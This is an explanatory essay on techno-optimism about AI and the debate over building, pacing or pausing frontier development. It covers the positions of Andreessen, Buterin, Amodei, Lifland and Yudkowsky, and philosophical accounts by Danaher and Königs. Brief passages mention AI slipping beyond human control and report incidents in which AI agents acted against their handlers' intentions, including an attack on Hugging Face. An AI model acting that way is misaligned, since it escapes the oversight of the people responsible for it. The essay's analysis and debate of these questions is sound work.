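# Techno-optimism about AI and the argument for building rather than pausing

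## The dispute and its main positions

Techno-optimism, following the philosopher John Danaher, is the stance that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail over the bad. Techno-optimists about artificial intelligence (AI) hold that advanced AI can make human life much better, such as by curing diseases and reducing poverty, and that people who want those results should help build and steer it. Some of their opponents would build the same systems more slowly, and others would forbid them. For decades, mostly philosophers and science fiction writers debated these questions. By September 2026, as Business Standard's *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026) recounts, Barack Obama was urging his party to draw up a plan for governing AI and Donald Trump was likening AI's critics to "very negative forces".

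### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for it. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) say they offer no precise definition and mean only an AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence over a range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The distinction matters because some people who want AGI soon do not want superintelligence, or do not want it yet.

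Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people intend and value. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from November 2026, warns that even complete success at alignment might leave people with little say over events, because a system vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control.

The transition is the period in which AI comes to match and then exceed humans at most work and research. It could be short if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which a model creates its own improved successors and no person directs the work (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

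A pause is a deliberate halt to some part of AI development, for a set time or until some condition holds. Pacing means slowing development without halting it, so that safety work and institutions can keep up. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, its chief executive called it a delay, while the forum user StanislavKrym (2026) called it a pause in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Both words fit, because the company halted one run and the field as a whole slowed a little at most.

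### Three questions that people run together

The debate is about whether advanced AI would be good for people, whether anyone should build it at all, and how fast they should build it. Much of the confusion comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others.

Fisher and Severini ask a question that comes before all three: whether AI will transform society at all. They call people who expect it to "transformationalists" and people who doubt it "skeptics". The keenest accelerationist and the strictest prohibitionist are both transformationalists, since both believe that AI could soon remake the world. A skeptic can think the accelerationist's hopes and the prohibitionist's fears are equally exaggerated.

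People's expectations about whether AI will be good for people do not fully determine whether they favor building it now. Someone who expects very good results may still want to wait if waiting makes those results more likely. Others may build AI despite expecting harm, because they believe a more careless developer will otherwise get there first.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the chance of disaster from AI isn't fixed, because developers and governments can change it by their choices. In his view, how to build AI therefore matters as much as whether to build it. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI likewise says that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future. Both companies' support for building is therefore conditional,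 and much of their dispute with critics is about whether the conditions are met.

The question of speed depends more on measurement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR also cautioned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and so might overstate the real gain.

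By contrast, the technology writer Ramez Naam draws on records of actual work inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that AI manages far shorter tasks there than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap has been growing. He had hardly any data from Anthropic, so his findings and the previous ones could both be true. But they imply different amounts of time before self-improvement, and a case for slowing down that rests on its being imminent is much weaker if Naam's data are the better guide.

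### The range of positions

Views on whether to build AI, and how fast, form a range. Accelerationists such as the investor Marc Andreessen are at one end. At the other are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for an international ban. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, falls between them with his proposal to speed up protective technologies. Amodei also holds a middle position, as does Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026).

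| Position | What it wants done | What it fears most | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationism | Develop AI faster, with as little restraint as possible | Lost benefits, and rules that shield large incumbents | Andreessen |
| Building with deliberate steering | Keep building, and direct the work towards safeguards and protective uses | Careless or malicious builders, authoritarian states among them | Buterin; Amodei in his founding plan for Anthropic |
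| Pacing | Keep building, more slowly, under outside checks and legal limits | AI that advances faster than people can study or control it | Amodei in 2026; OpenAI in part |
| Conditional pause | Halt AI research and development, seek an international deal, resume slowly only if talks fail | Superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it | Lifland |
| Long prohibition | Ban superintelligence by treaty, with no fixed end date | Human extinction | Yudkowsky and Soares |

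Accelerationists differ from everyone below them in the table largely in their view of regulators. In 2023 Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, described some of AI's pessimists as chief executives who would profit from a government-blessed cartel. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the same charge against Amodei's proposals from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. Le Pogam objects that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it, and that regulating companies that can afford large legal teams lets those companies write the rules.

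People who favour pacing differ on what to limit. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a frontier model and using it to help build the next one, so that humans have time to study it. OpenAI proposes capability thresholds, with proof of adequate safeguards required before anyone passes each one. It suggests measuring capability with perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests. Amodei's rule would limit how fast models improve one another. OpenAI's would also limit how far superintelligence may surpass people, though that limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

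Supporters of pacing and supporters of a conditional pause disagree about how long AI development would need to be slowed. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, the United States would lose its lead long before the safety work was finished, and domestic limits on the pace of development would not be enough without an agreement with China. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but Lifland reads him as thinking that careful choices at home could achieve most of what is needed. If China seemed determined to race whatever it was offered, Lifland would end the pause and have development resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

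Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, comes closer to supporting prohibition in *Being Against Handoverism*. "Handoverism" is the plan, stated or not, of letting AIs take charge. Mowshowitz says that every alternative he knows of is either worse or unstable, except for not building superintelligent AI. He doesn't claim that no better plan could exist, and he says he would welcome one.

People also change their positions. In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his call for limits was not a natural position for him to be excited about. Business Standard's editorial writers had already suspected that such appeals were mostly for show, given the money at stake.

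### Where the optimism comes from

The modern hope that knowledge will remake human life is about four centuries old. Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, published soon after his death in 1626, describes an island whose college of researchers works to extend human power over nature. The Marquis de Condorcet went further in his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (1795), arguing that human improvement has no fixed limit and that medicine would keep lengthening life. He considered the objection that a growing population might outrun its food, and answered that people would by then have learned to have fewer children. Thomas Malthus wrote his essay on population partly to rebut him. In the twentieth century the economist Julian Simon defended the optimists' view. His book *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) argues that scarcity raises prices, which leads people to look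 for substitutes, and that human ingenuity is therefore the resource that matters most. From 1988 the Extropians, a largely Californian circle around the philosopher Max More, extended this optimism to longer lives, enhanced minds and thinking machines. Their mailing list's members included Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later did much to popularise the fear that AI could end humanity.

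Fisher and Severini also trace a habit of extrapolating curves that accompanied this hope. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge named three forces that would carry technology past human limits: steady acceleration, an explosion of machine intelligence, and competition to get there first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil conceded that any single technology levels off, but argued that a faster-growing one then replaces it, so overall growth stays exponential until humans and machines merge in the mid-2040s. Bostrom was more careful, making the prospect depend on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible at all. Fisher and Severini add that belief in AI's inevitability creates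 pressure to be first. This is awkward for optimists who argue that people should build AI because it is coming anyway, since making that argument helps to bring AI about.

In 2023 these old disagreements became a public fight. An open letter in March called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May leading researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Andreessen responded that autumn with a techno-optimist manifesto, and Buterin with a more guarded one. Hinton attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

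### Late 2026

At the start of December 2026, AI capability is advancing quickly but unevenly. Google has released four frontier models since mid-October. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extended its tests to longer and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Yet when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI is stronger in mathematics, where software can check an answer. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof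 he had developed with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. The next day *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the 17 million lines of computer-checkable proof as correct, although no human yet fully understands the argument, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard remarked in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Ordinary businesses are adopting AI slowly, according to Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*. On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits, after each company had held back some of its own work, but Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, still described a halt as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland replied within a day that this did not go far enough. Congress has yet to pass the speed limit Amodei wants, though Lotz notes that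 calls for restrictions are building as power in Washington is about to change hands.

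## What techno-optimism has to prove

Amodei and Andreessen disagree about how fast to build AI, but both expect it to do people a great deal of good. In a 2022 essay, Danaher, of the University of Galway, worked out what anyone who expects this of technology must show. Critics can use his analysis as easily as supporters, because it separates claims that evidence could settle from claims about what is worth having.

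### The definition

Danaher calls techno-optimism a stance, which is broader than a forecast because it can include hopes and a readiness to act as well as beliefs. He defines it as the stance that technology helps the good to prevail. This is called the preponderance account because it requires more good than bad overall.

Many people would use a looser definition and call anyone who thinks technology makes things better a techno-optimist. In *In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism*, Danaher asks what "better" is relative to. He is replying to Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a philosopher of human enhancement and self-described "positive pessimist" who believes that life is mostly suffering and that technology relieves some of it. Danaher sees little sense in calling that optimism, since on Sorgner's view the bad still outweighs the good. He offers his stricter definition as more useful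 but does not claim that it matches ordinary speech.

The view has weak, moderate and strong forms, which differ in how far the good prevails, how certain this is, and how large a part technology plays. A weak form holds that the good will probably prevail by a little, with technology as one cause among several. Kurzweil holds a very strong form. *Competing narratives in AI ethics* (Watson, Mökander and Floridi, 2024) attributes to him the view that technology is both necessary and sufficient for good social outcomes. A person's optimism can also be strong on one dimension and weak on another. For example, someone might expect immense gains from AI but think them only slightly more likely than not.

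Optimists also differ about whose good they mean. Danaher says optimism about one's own life is fairly easy to defend, but optimism about the whole universe for all time is very hard to defend because physics predicts a long slide into disorder. His own version falls between the two and covers humans and their "posthuman successors". If AI systems count as successors, a future in which they thrive after replacing people might satisfy his definition, so an optimist about AI has to say who is included.

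### Four premises, applied to advanced AI

Whatever its strength, the view needs an argument with four premises. Danaher built them on earlier work by the philosopher Margaret Boden, and Watson and colleagues restate them:

1. Facts: people can gather the relevant facts.
2. Values: there are criteria by which to judge those facts.
3. Evaluation: judged by those criteria, the facts come out positive on balance.
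4. Technology: technology plays a crucial part in producing that result.

The first three premises support optimism of any kind, and the fourth makes it techno-optimism. Here is one way to apply all four to advanced AI.

| Premise | The claim about advanced AI | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | It will speed up medical research and raise output; it will also displace workers and carry some chance of catastrophe | Empirical, and mostly forecast |
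| Values | Long and healthy lives, escape from poverty, control over one's own life and humanity's survival are good | Moral |
| Evaluation | The gains outweigh the harms and the risks | Mixed: sizes and probabilities are empirical, weights are moral |
| Technology | AI is a main cause of the gains, and other means would not achieve nearly as much | Empirical, about cause and effect |

The facts premise already has some support. Watson and colleagues point to machine learning in drug discovery and in the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines. They also describe a racially biased algorithm that screened millions of American patients. Simulations suggested that correcting it would nearly triple the number of Black patients who got medical attention for chronic illness. But these are narrow systems. For AGI, the premise still rests on predictions, and experts' predictions vary. *The economic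 alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which about two thirds of computer scientists thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. In the same survey, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to catastrophic outcomes such as human extinction.

The values premise is harder to defend when values conflict, even though hardly anyone is against health. O'Neill and colleagues cite a systematic review of research on AI and wellbeing in which roughly half the studies were positive and half negative. The positive findings clustered around income, health and cognitive abilities, and the negative ones around inequality, social relationships and employment. This tally cannot measure AI's net effect, but it does suggest that two people could accept the same findings and reach opposite evaluations because one cares most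 about health and the other about equality. Danaher also considers critics who dispute the optimist's values altogether, and critics who say that people get used to every gain and end up no happier.

Techno-optimism assumes that AI will play a large part in producing the benefits it predicts, a premise that is easy to overlook. If an AI system designs a cure, doctors must still test it, factories must make it and health services must pay for it. If those steps already hold medicine back more than a lack of ideas does, AI will contribute less than the optimist assumes.

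Watson and colleagues use the template to sort critics of AI by the premise they attack. Kate Crawford, who traces the mining and the low-paid data work behind AI, accepts that the systems are powerful but disputes the evaluation premise. Meredith Broussard disputes the technology premise. She argues that social problems are not purely material, so we should not expect technical fixes to solve them. More radical sceptics hold that all supposed facts are irreducibly subjective. If they were right, the optimist's argument would fail, but critics would also be unable to show that AI does any harm.

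Even if all four premises are true, they don't settle how fast to build. The conclusion "so build it now" needs a fifth premise, that building now would lead to better results than building more slowly or building narrower tools.

### Whether the good must prevail or only increase

Peter Königs, a philosopher at TU Dortmund, answered Danaher in the same year. In his view, someone who firmly believes that technology will make the world much better is a techno-optimist, whether or not she thinks good outweighs evil overall. The preponderance account looks even stranger when applied to a single invention, since a person can be optimistic about gene editing without thinking it will make good outweigh evil in the whole world. Königs argues that people care about techno-optimism because they want to know whether to press ahead with a technology, regulate it or stop it, and for that they need to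 know only whether it will make things better or worse.

Königs refines the idea that "technology makes things better" because nobody knows in advance what a technology will do. On his account, an optimist considers the possible outcomes, with their probabilities and value, and judges them favourable as a whole, meaning that one should prefer the technology's arrival to the status quo. A technology that is certain to help meets this standard, and so does one that will probably help a lot and might do trivial harm. Königs also considers a technology with roughly an 80% chance of net benefit and a 20% chance of human extinction. He says that someone who believes a technology has these odds is a pessimist about it, even though she expects it to turn out well.

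The two accounts differ on this case. On Danaher's, a 20% chance of disaster makes an optimist's view less certain, though she might still hold a moderate form of it, while on Königs's it can turn her into a pessimist. Königs admits that he leaves "favourable" vague. One simple way to make it exact is to compare expected gains and losses. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *G* the value of success and *L* the size of the loss, the gamble is favourable when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. The loss must then be less than nine times the gain at a 10% risk, and less than four times the gain at 20%. Surveys of computer scientists can't settle whether the loss from extinction would be nine times the gain from a flourishing AI future or a million times, because that is a moral question.

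The choice matters in other cases too. Someone may think that antibiotics and electricity keep the good ahead of the bad, but that superintelligence would put all of that good at risk. She is a techno-optimist on Danaher's account and a pessimist about AI on Königs's. The second label is more informative for anyone deciding what to do about AI.

Still, Königs's comparison with the status quo is too narrow for a debate about timing. Watson and colleagues argue that people can evaluate an AI system only against the available alternatives. For instance, an algorithm that allocates public benefits usually replaces bureaucratic rules that have their own faults, so it is fair to judge the algorithm by whether it does better than those rules. Similarly, AGI next year might be better than no AGI but worse than AGI in ten years.

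### The sustainability critique

One objection critics raise to Danaher's premises is that technology's benefits cannot last if the good life depends on economic growth and growth depends on using up finite resources. Freethink's *How to be a techno-optimist* recounts Danaher's reply that technology has been getting less exploitative as it improves. A drink can took 85 grams of aluminium in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011, after designers began using computers.

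Post-growth economists, who reject rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries, find this kind of answer inadequate. O'Neill and colleagues criticize effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement. By their account, its supporters believe that everything good comes from growth, that human wants are infinite, and that intelligence and energy use should drive each other upwards without end. O'Neill and colleagues are most troubled by the movement's faith in free markets to guide this expansion.

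Their main objection to efficiency is the rebound effect, in which the owners of a more efficient factory usually use the savings to produce more. Environmental impact depends on total use, not use per unit. A drink can now needs 85% less aluminium, for example, but total aluminium use for cans has fallen only if the number of cans has grown by a factor of less than about 6.7. More than 80% of the studies that O'Neill and colleagues cite on AI's environmental impact portray it as positive, but most of those studies examine how AI could help with a particular problem and leave out how it might affect the size of the economy.

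This objection is strongest when optimists expect the most growth. Forecasts of AI's economic effect range from marginal to explosive. If AI adds a few percent to output over a decade, ordinary efficiency gains might offset the extra use of resources. If it doubles the size of the economy, people would have to halve the resources used per unit of output to keep total use from rising.

An optimist can respond with Julian Simon's argument about prices and substitutes. That argument works for aluminium, which somebody owns and sells, but not for a stable climate, which has no price unless governments impose one. O'Neill and colleagues propose doing so through taxes that reflect environmental damage, or through hard caps on resource use, including the energy that data centres consume. Under a firm cap, efficiency gains can no longer increase total use. So the critique refutes the idea of unlimited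 growth in energy and materials, but is compatible with advanced AI in an economy with enforced limits.

O'Neill and colleagues also make the bolder claim that AGI would be much less dangerous in an economy that did not pursue growth, but they do not model or test it. They reason partly that an AI trained to pursue endless growth might treat people as raw material, yet developers do not currently train language models to maximise GDP. Their point about competition is stronger, since companies that race for profit have less time for safety. But governments could still race for military advantage even if every company became a cooperative.

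### The insufficiency critique

Someone has to vote for a cap and enforce it, and no machine can do that on its own. O'Neill and colleagues object that technology is not enough, using climate change as their example. They say renewable energy is already cheaper than fossil fuel, but vested interests, misinformation and the structure of the economy stand in the way. AI might supply more solutions that people then fail to use.

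*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, describes the belief, held by some of them, that technology is better than any other way of solving problems. Those who hold it often also treat technology as a neutral tool. Together, these views let them blame bad actors when something goes wrong and then offer better technology as the cure.

Danaher's modest techno-optimist accepts that technology alone is not enough, as Freethink notes. The fourth premise requires only that technology play a key part, and the climate example fits this. Decades of engineering made renewables cheap, and their low price makes the political task easier but does not complete it.

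A second reply to the insufficiency critique is less successful. Danaher understands technology broadly, and his list of the modern technologies that keep life good includes constitutional democracy and the rule of law alongside antibiotics and central heating. If institutions are technologies, the critique no longer applies, but only because the word then covers nearly everything people do on purpose. A treaty banning superintelligence would also be a technology, and Yudkowsky and Soares would count as techno-optimists because they want one. The premise is informative about AI only if "technology" means machines and software.

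On that narrower meaning, AI poses a problem that solar panels don't, because it can damage the institutions it depends on. O'Neill and colleagues warn that AI-generated misinformation may weaken governments, and with them the oversight that keeps AI safe. An optimist therefore has to show both that institutions have a necessary part to play and that they will still be able to play it once AI is widespread.

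### The irrationality critique

Other critics say that techno-optimists believe what they would like to believe. Psychologists have found that such thinking is common in everyday life. Bortolotti (2018), in *Optimism, Agency, and Success*, reports that people accept good news about their future and tend to dismiss bad news. She calls the resulting beliefs unwarranted, though they can still be true. For example, a driver who thinks he is better than average may well be right, but he would think so even if he were wrong.

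People's views of AI seem to follow their views of technology in general. *Conditional Values* (2026), an analysis of survey data from many countries, finds that belief in the benefits of science and technology predicts a favourable view of AI more consistently than anything else. But leaving out the question about that belief lowers the model's accuracy by only about 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Judging AI by a general impression of technology is reasonable if AI resembles earlier technologies, but less so if it differs in important ways, such as by acting on its own. A LessWrong essay, *techno humanism is techno optimism for the 21st century*, compares techno-optimism to early economic theories, which were often right about the economies of their day and wrong about later ones.

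Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, whom Fisher and Severini cite, make the harsher charge that techno-optimism and the kind of transhumanism it supports rest less on science than on a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and a new eugenics.

Optimists can make a similar accusation in return. In *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics*, Königs (2025) argues that the way the discipline is organised pushes AI ethicists to portray AI critically, which makes their overall picture too gloomy. Such accusations are a reason to check the other side's evidence more carefully, but they cannot show that its conclusion is wrong. A field that rewards fault-finding may find real faults, and an AI investor may still be right about medicine. Readers who distrust both camps still have to assess the four premises.

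Another possible reply to the critique is that a belief that goes beyond the evidence might still be worth holding if holding it helps make it true. Danaher's own position draws on this reply.

### Danaher's modest defence

Danaher concludes that the strong forms of techno-optimism are not defensible, because nobody can establish the premises with the confidence they require. What he defends is a modest form based on agency, people's capacity to pursue goals and affect what happens. His argument runs roughly as follows:

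1. Whether the good prevails depends partly on what people do together.
2. People have the power to create institutions that produce good technologies and select among them.
3. People who believe they have this power are more likely to use it, and to persist after setbacks.
4. In the words that Freethink quotes, "acting on that belief in a cautious and sensible manner" makes a good outcome more likely.

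People therefore have reason to adopt the belief and act on it, even if they cannot show that the good will prevail. If their effort would raise the chance of a good future from 30% to 40%, it is worthwhile, even though failure would still be more likely than success.

The third step is a psychological claim, and Bortolotti offers some evidence for it. In the research she reviews, people who idealised their romantic partners had happier and more stable relationships, partly because the partners came to live up to the ideal. But students with inflated ideas of their academic ability got no better grades than realistic students, and over time they lost interest in their studies. Bortolotti concludes that whether optimism leads to success depends less on how far the belief departs from reality than on whether it supports people's sense that they are competent and that their goals are desirable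 and attainable.

Not all of this carries over to AI. A husband who notices that his wife thinks well of him can try to deserve it, but engineers' confidence in an untested safety method does not make the method work better. Persistence probably does carry over, since a team that expects to solve alignment is more likely to keep working on it. Yet most of these studies concern individuals pursuing their own goals. Danaher's argument depends on the same effect occurring in companies and governments, whose mistakes harm people who never shared their optimism.

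Bortolotti also warns that optimism can make people feel invulnerable, so that they ignore obstacles and take needless risks. In a blog post, *The Case for Irrational Optimism* (2018), Danaher calls the belief that one is invulnerable an optimistic form of fatalism. That rules out one popular kind of confidence about AI, the belief that things will work out because they always have, since a person who believes this has no need to do anything.

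### A reason to act or a reason to build

The American philosopher William James imagined a climber in the Alps whose only escape is a terrible leap. If he trusts himself he will probably make it, and if he hesitates he will probably fall, so he does well to believe he can. But if there were also a path around the chasm, the same confidence would help him walk it, so the value of confidence would not help him choose between the path and the leap.

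Danaher's defence has the same limit, because each step also works for a pause. People can create institutions that halt dangerous research, those who believe this will try harder to create them, and careful effort makes success more likely. Lifland's international deal requires at least as much faith in collective action as any laboratory's plan for safe superintelligence. Danaher's own wording includes selecting among technologies, which means rejecting some.

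The defence is also hard to reconcile with a common argument for building, that AI is coming whatever anyone does. If people cannot affect whether or when superintelligence arrives, the first step of the defence is weaker. An optimist could reply that people can steer AI's development even though they cannot stop it. That position is coherent, but it needs evidence about what governments and companies can control, which optimism does not provide.

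The 2018 post raises another difficulty. On Bortolotti's theory, people need to believe that their goal is worthwhile and that they can reach it. Danaher admits that he often lacks the first belief, and says he would want to be sure he was making the right kind of dent in the universe before making one. Many of AI's critics similarly think engineers can build superintelligence but doubt that anyone should want it, so telling them to have more confidence in human ability does not address their doubt.

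Treating a good outcome as possible gives people a reason to act rather than despair or become complacent. To justify building AI, an optimist must also show that effort put into building it raises the chance of a good outcome more than the same effort put into slowing it, governing it or developing something else.

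## The case for taking part in building AI

Andreessen, the effective accelerationists and Buterin all say that building AI should be part of working towards a good future. They disagree about what will steer AI towards good results. Andreessen relies on markets, the effective accelerationists on a tendency they see in physics, and Buterin on deliberate human choice.

### Markets, physics and human choice

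In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023), Andreessen argues that economies grow only through more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can keep growth going indefinitely. He says that markets determine which technologies get made and, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that no planner could gather the knowledge that buyers and sellers express through prices. He borrows the philosopher Nick Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the loop in which inventions create wealth and wealth pays for more inventions. He responds to the worry that inventors will keep the gains by citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that they capture only about 2% of the value they create.

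On this view nobody has to choose a direction for AI, because people will buy only the products they find useful. Andreessen names the precautionary principle as an enemy. The term covers a family of rules for restricting activities that may do grave harm, even if the harm hasn't been proven. He also calls deaths "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but people held it back.

Markets work less well when the harm falls on people outside the sale. A company that slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe keeps its profit, while everyone shares the risk. Andreessen had given an answer of sorts a few months earlier in "Why AI Will Save the World", where he called the fear that AI might decide to kill people a category error, because a machine has no aims of its own. But an AI agent can do damage whether or not it wants anything in the human sense, and his argument was easier to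 accept in 2023 than it is now. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* recounts incidents in which agents acted in ways their handlers had not intended, including the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 with online notes by two people who called themselves Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The notes start from the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to settle into arrangements that absorb and dissipate more of it. Jezos and bayeslord extend this idea to life, then markets, then AI, and urge people to follow what they call the "will of the universe" by helping intelligence spread. Fisher and Severini recount that Kurzweil similarly traced his law of accelerating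 returns back to the Big Bang and called the merger of humans with machines "our destiny".

England's hypothesis concerns physical systems under particular conditions, and extending it from atoms to stock markets is only an analogy. Even if the extension were sound, it would not establish what people should value. For example, forest fires dissipate energy very effectively, but nobody thinks this is a reason to start them.

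Buterin published "My techno-optimism" a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees that technology has mostly been very good for people and that delaying it does harm. But he treats AI as a special case, because it could become a new kind of mind that outcompetes humans. He doesn't expect the pursuit of profit to produce the right technologies by itself, and he calls for "active human intention" in choosing them. He calls his proposal d/acc, where the d stands for defensive but can also stand for decentralised. It aims to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without handing power to a central protector. His examples include air filtration, vaccines, secure software and tools that help people check claims online.

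In a follow-up of January 2025, Buterin, one of the best-known techno-optimists, addressed the worry that superintelligence might arrive before this protective work was ready. He would first make people legally liable for the harm their AI systems do. If that were too weak, he would favour having the ability to cut the world's available AI computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two, which would be close to a pause. Large AI machines would need new digital signatures from several international bodies every week to keep running.

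It can be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. An air filter is no use as a weapon, but an AI system that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. As AI becomes more general, calling it "defensive" becomes less informative.

### Shaping AI by building it

Amodei's reason for building is more practical than any of these. It goes roughly like this:

1. Several companies and countries can build powerful AI, so one company's refusal would not prevent it.
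2. How dangerous AI turns out to be depends heavily on how its makers build it.
3. A careful company at the frontier can influence how others build, and one that stays out has much less influence.
4. This influence does more good than the company's contribution to the race does harm.
5. So careful people should take part.

Amodei calls the mechanism behind the third premise a "race to the top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's example of asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Amodei says that after a few recruits do so, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but notes that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is proud of, so its rivals may get a false idea of what recruits care about. He is more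 troubled by the fourth premise. Anthropic pursues superintelligence partly to have this influence, and its pursuit encourages others to do the same. He also considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, and adds that a company could set the same example from second place.

Others think a careful company has to be in front. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that precautions such as closer monitoring or a delayed training run are expensive, and that a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, he says, trailing companies would catch up and take bigger risks. (Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it.)

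The strength of this argument depends on the size of the lead. Mint's columnist doubts that even a lab with a self-improving model would stay ahead by more than a month or two, because rivals find the same techniques and hire each other's staff. A company two months ahead can spend at most two months on caution before its rivals catch up. That may be enough time to fix a known fault, but it helps little if learning to align superintelligence takes years.

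Individual researchers may have more influence than this suggests. Drago points out in *Technocalvinism* that very few people can advance the frontier. Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when he declined, reportedly added another half a billion. Someone that hard to replace can change a company by joining it, slow it down by leaving, or do more good elsewhere. This scarcity is a reason to choose carefully, but it doesn't by itself favour building.

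A company can also keep some influence while it holds back. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a pause in which a frontier lab would stop its training runs on terms it sets for itself, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if other labs didn't pause in response. The lab would still have its models, customers and expertise, so Amodei's third premise can be true without supporting uninterrupted building.

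### A duty to create beneficial technology

Andreessen's talk of murder implies that people who could build AI have a duty to do so. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) makes a related but more careful argument that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. It begins with two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while mothers and babies died in births that the forceps could have made safer. In 1959 the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt, and Volvo let other manufacturers use it for free. The belt has saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

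One of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments is about beneficence, the moral reason to do good for others. Act consequentialists, who think everyone must always bring about the best results they can, would say that companies must share a powerful technology to whatever extent does the most good. Many people find this too demanding, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recognize, so they use a weaker principle, that people ought to do a very great good when it comes with only a "little or minor cost" to them. The makers of an advanced technology can often do this much good, at this little cost, by sharing its benefits more widely.

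An optimist could turn the same principle into a duty to build:

1. People who can achieve something extraordinarily good at little or minor cost to themselves ought to do it.
2. Advanced AI would be extraordinarily good for people everywhere.
3. Some people can build it at little or minor cost to themselves.
4. So those people ought to build it.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't draw this conclusion. They limit their claim to technologies that people can expect to be enormously valuable, depending on how the technologies are shared and used, and they allow that AI might fall short of that. The second premise is therefore what optimists and their critics dispute.

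One objection to the third premise is that frontier AI takes vast amounts of money and effort. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer a similar objection by weighing the money and effort against the gain, so that even a very large sum can be minor if it helps billions of people. The philosopher Richard Miller disagrees. For him, a duty's burden depends on how much the person who has it must give up, and no amount of benefit to others cancels that out. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that this needs more work.

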